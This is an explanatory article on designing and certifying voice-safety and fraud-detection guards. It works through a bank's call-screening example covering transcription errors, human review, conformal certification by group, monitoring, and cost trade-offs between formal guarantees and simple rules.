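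Roblox has always tested the model on human labels, which can reveal these blind spots. It also trained the latest version on 29,000 hours of human-labeled speech, alongside 250,000 hours of machine-labeled speech. This version detects 61% of violations with a false alarm rate of 1%, according to Roblox's *Upgrading Our Voice Safety Classifier With 22 New Languages* (2026). If 1% of clips were violations, 10,000 clips would produce 61 correct flags and 99 false alarms. That may be acceptable for Roblox, which starts with warnings, but a bank that used a similarly accurate filter to block transfers would need a second check.

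### Training on the recognizer's mistakes

Kang and colleagues kept the transcript but trained their guard on text with realistic transcription errors, which they produced by converting written examples to speech and transcribing them again. The guard's accuracy at telling safe from unsafe content rose from 90.2% to 93.6% on one set of recordings and from 93.2% to 95.9% on another. This cut its classification errors by between a third and two fifths.

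The test recordings also used synthetic speech, so the gain may be smaller with real callers. In *An Investigation Into Explainable Audio Hate Speech Detection*, training on machine transcripts gave worse results than training on correct text, perhaps because the classifier adapted too closely to one recognizer's errors. Training with several recognizers and many kinds of noise should reduce that risk, but it can't restore an amount missing from the transcript.

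AudioGuard also has a separate detector for sounds such as a child's voice or a gunshot. Rules combine its scores with the transcript guard's to produce a decision to allow, block or review. This detector accounts for most of AudioGuard's advantage. On one set of recordings, AudioGuard identified both the voice and the content correctly 83.2% of the time, compared with 35.7% for Gemini 3. On content alone, the two were almost level at 93.6% and 93.4%. The results need some caution because, on another set, the combined accuracy (89.0%) is higher than the accuracy on sound alone (79.0%), which is impossible if both parts have to be right.

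The bank would benefit from both a better recognizer and error training. When 60% of fraud is on noisy lines, the transcript guard misses 13.5% of fraudulent calls, and the audio guard from the earlier example would miss 23.8%. If error training cut the transcript guard's misses on corrupted transcripts from 50% to 33%, its overall miss rate would fall to 10.3%. Halving the recognizer's failures on noisy lines instead would lower the rate to 9.4%, and doing both would lower it to 7.8%. The bank would still need a way to handle doubtful calls.

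### The procedure in eight steps

The table combines the methods for reliability, abstention, certification and monitoring. It is a synthesis of separate lines of research, not an established standard.

| Step | What the bank does | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Labels final outcomes | Recordings, including harmful calls found without the guard | The right verdict for each call, and human transcripts for some |
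| 2 | Builds a reliability signal | Recordings with machine and human transcripts | The probability that each transcript is adequate |
| 3 | Combines it with the guard's estimate | Both probabilities, and the harm rate among corrupted transcripts | One probability of harm for each call |
| 4 | Chooses the fallbacks | Staff capacity, reviewers' error rates and cheaper checks | A plan for abstention and a plan for failed certification |
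| 5 | Sets thresholds by cost | The probabilities of harm and the cost of each outcome | A fixed rule for allowing, blocking or abstaining |
| 6 | Certifies the whole procedure by group | Labeled calls that steps 2 to 5 didn't use, and an error limit | A pass or fail for each group |
| 7 | Audits allowed calls at random | Live calls | An estimate of the current miss rate |
| 8 | Recertifies after any change | The new version and stored recordings | A new certificate, or a switch to the fallback |

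Steps 2 and 3 use error predictors and calibration, and step 5 uses the cost rule. Step 6 can use *Learn then Test*, and if certification fails, stage-wise checks can help find the fault. Steps 7 and 8 use monitors and adaptive thresholds.

The fallbacks come before the thresholds because reviewers' mistakes change which calls are worth reviewing. The fallbacks also have to be in place before certification. Otherwise, the bank could certify a guard that abstains on all its hardest calls and never find out that its staff then approve them.

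Certification needs fresh data because the threshold that did best on one set of calls probably did so partly by luck. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies *Learn then Test* to robots and also fixes the number of test runs in advance. The designer tests the complete system because safety margins calibrated for its parts can fail once the robot acts on them.

Testing complete runs also takes less data. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) compares limits on each step of an AI agent's work with a limit on the whole task. If at most 5% of ten-step tasks may be unsafe, the union bound allows a 0.5% miss rate per step. Conformal risk control needs at least 199 calibration cases to meet that per-step limit, compared with at least 19 when calibrating on whole tasks.

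The certificate is valid even if the reliability signal isn't calibrated, because step 6 counts final outcomes. A bad signal leads to more misses or more reviews, and the procedure may then fail its test. The bank can therefore experiment freely in steps 2 to 5, as long as it keeps the certification calls separate.

Some guards return only "allow" or "block", so there is no threshold to set. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) varies the guard's instructions instead. The designer writes several candidate prompts and certifies one, treating each prompt as a threshold setting.

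The closest published system is CompCRC, Sun and colleagues' method for cascades. It also uses separate data to build, choose and certify a rule; in the tests, these steps used 255, 1,000 and 1,020 questions. It doesn't certify by group or count its fallbacks' errors, and Sun and colleagues leave changing conditions to future work.

*SAGE* (2026) supplies some of the missing parts. It sends uncertain cases to review if review is authorized and otherwise applies a preset action. Each approval covers one combination of model, prompt, tools and routing, and expires on a set date, so someone has to renew it even if nobody has noticed a change.

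### The bank's calls from start to finish

As before, the bank receives 100,000 calls a month, of which 1,000 are fraudulent, and 600 of those come from noisy lines. The simplest policy is to send every noisy call (20% of traffic) to staff. On clear lines the guard misses 5% + 2% × 45% = 5.9% of fraud. Those lines carry 40% of the fraud, so the bank misses 2.4% of all fraud if staff catch all the fraud in the calls they review. If staff miss one fraudulent call in ten, noisy lines add 60% × 10% = 6%, and the total is 8.4%.

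Reviewers account for about 60 of the 84 missed frauds, so improving their error rate would now help most. Halving it would lower the total miss rate to 5.4%, while halving the guard's misses on adequate transcripts would lower it only to 7.4%. Halving the recognizer's failures on noisy lines was previously the better fix, but it would not change the miss rate now because staff listen to all of those calls.

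The bank can also let the guard's blocks stand and send reviewers only the noisy calls that the guard would allow. A fraudster on a noisy line then has to get past both the guard and the reviewers. The guard misses 18.5% of fraud on those lines, so if the reviewers' mistakes are independent of the guard's, the two together miss 1.9% and the total falls to 3.5%. If the guard also misses every fraud that the reviewers miss, the total stays at 8.4%. But honest callers whom the guard blocks on noisy lines no longer get a review.

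Certifying each group separately shows why this change may be worthwhile. Suppose the bank wants to certify that it misses at most 10% of fraud on each kind of line. If staff decide every noisy call, the miss rate on noisy lines is exactly 10%. The test would then fail at least 95% of the time, however many calls the bank checked, even though the overall miss rate of 8.4% is within the limit. With a true miss rate of 1.9% on noisy lines, the bank would need to check about 70 fraudulent calls from those lines for an 80% chance of passing. For clear lines, where the rate is 5.9%, it would need about 350. These figures assume that a 5% chance of a false certificate is split equally between the two groups.

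The table calculates cost using the bank's figures of 100 for a missed fraud and 1 for a review, and leaves out false alarms. Reviewers miss one fraud in ten, independently of the guard. The last policy assumes a perfect reliability signal, which no real system has.

| Policy | Reviews a month | Frauds missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard alone | 0 | 135 | 13,500 |
| Review every noisy call | 20,000 | 84 | 28,400 |
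| Review noisy calls that the guard would allow | about 19,500 | 35 | 23,000 |
| Review corrupted transcripts that the guard would allow | about 7,500 | 50 | 12,500 |

Reviewing every noisy call costs about four times as much as the fraud it prevents, mainly because 70% of noisy calls have adequate transcripts. A bank that trusts its cost estimates shouldn't adopt this policy unless the guard wrongly blocks many honest callers on noisy lines. It should next invest in a better reliability signal, because only the last policy is cheaper than using the guard alone.

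Even 7,500 reviews a month are too many for staff who can handle 200 calls a day. If the bank first asks these callers to type the amount and this settles nine cases in ten, about 750 calls a month go to staff.

### Formal guarantees or simple rules

Designers disagree about how much effort to put into formal guarantees. Some want a certificate for every filter, while others prefer simple conservative rules and more testing.

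Certificates make it harder to mistake thin evidence, such as 30 test calls without a miss, for safety. Certifying each group separately also reveals failures that an average hides. *When accuracy hides risk* (2026) studies software that confirms during surgery that the surgeon has the view needed to proceed safely. Using conformal calibration by group instead of standard calibration reduced false confirmations from 49 to 23 in one comparison and from 51 to 17 in another.

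The main argument for simple rules is that certificates depend on future cases resembling past ones. The surgical researchers note that their guarantee doesn't exactly cover the system in use, so they also tested it on equipment vendors and countries left out of calibration. Priye and colleagues tested a gate that sorts users' requests and was supposed to be right at least 90% of the time. When out-of-scope requests rose to 30% of traffic, it was right only 75.3% of the time. Correcting for the exact change restored its accuracy to 93.5%, but the gate could then decide only 45.5% of requests. Monitoring was also slow, detecting only 11.3% of small shifts within 2,000 checks.

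Abstention doesn't reliably protect against such changes. *When Should a Low-Light Pipeline Generate?* (2026) tested a system that decides whether a generative model should brighten a dark photo. Blur raised the certified system's rate of harmful edits to as much as 56.9%, but a separate check flagged all the blurred photos, so the system abstained. Slight extra darkness raised the rate to 27.7%, and the check flagged only 32% of the darkened photos, which left the rate at 20.0%.

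A simple rule can avoid this problem if it doesn't depend on the uncertain model, as with the bank's 500-dollar check on transfer orders. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) recommends a similar design for robots, with monitors that get their information through separate channels and interventions that the main system can't bypass. But simple rules have drawbacks. A low transfer limit delays many honest customers, and fraudsters can stay under it by splitting a large transfer into several small ones.

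The choice depends mainly on whether the source of the errors adapts to the filter. Background noise doesn't, so a certificate can remain useful for months if audits show no change. Fraudsters look for ways around the filter, so a bank that has already measured its ordinary error rate would probably learn more by paying people to try to beat the filter than by labeling another thousand old calls.

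The two approaches also overlap. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* notes that certifying a single fixed rule only requires counting failures and calculating an exact upper limit on the failure rate. A designer who prefers testing can therefore get a certificate with little extra work by fixing the rule and the number of tests in advance. I would use the hard limit for large transfers, where one miss is expensive, and a certified guard for the rest.
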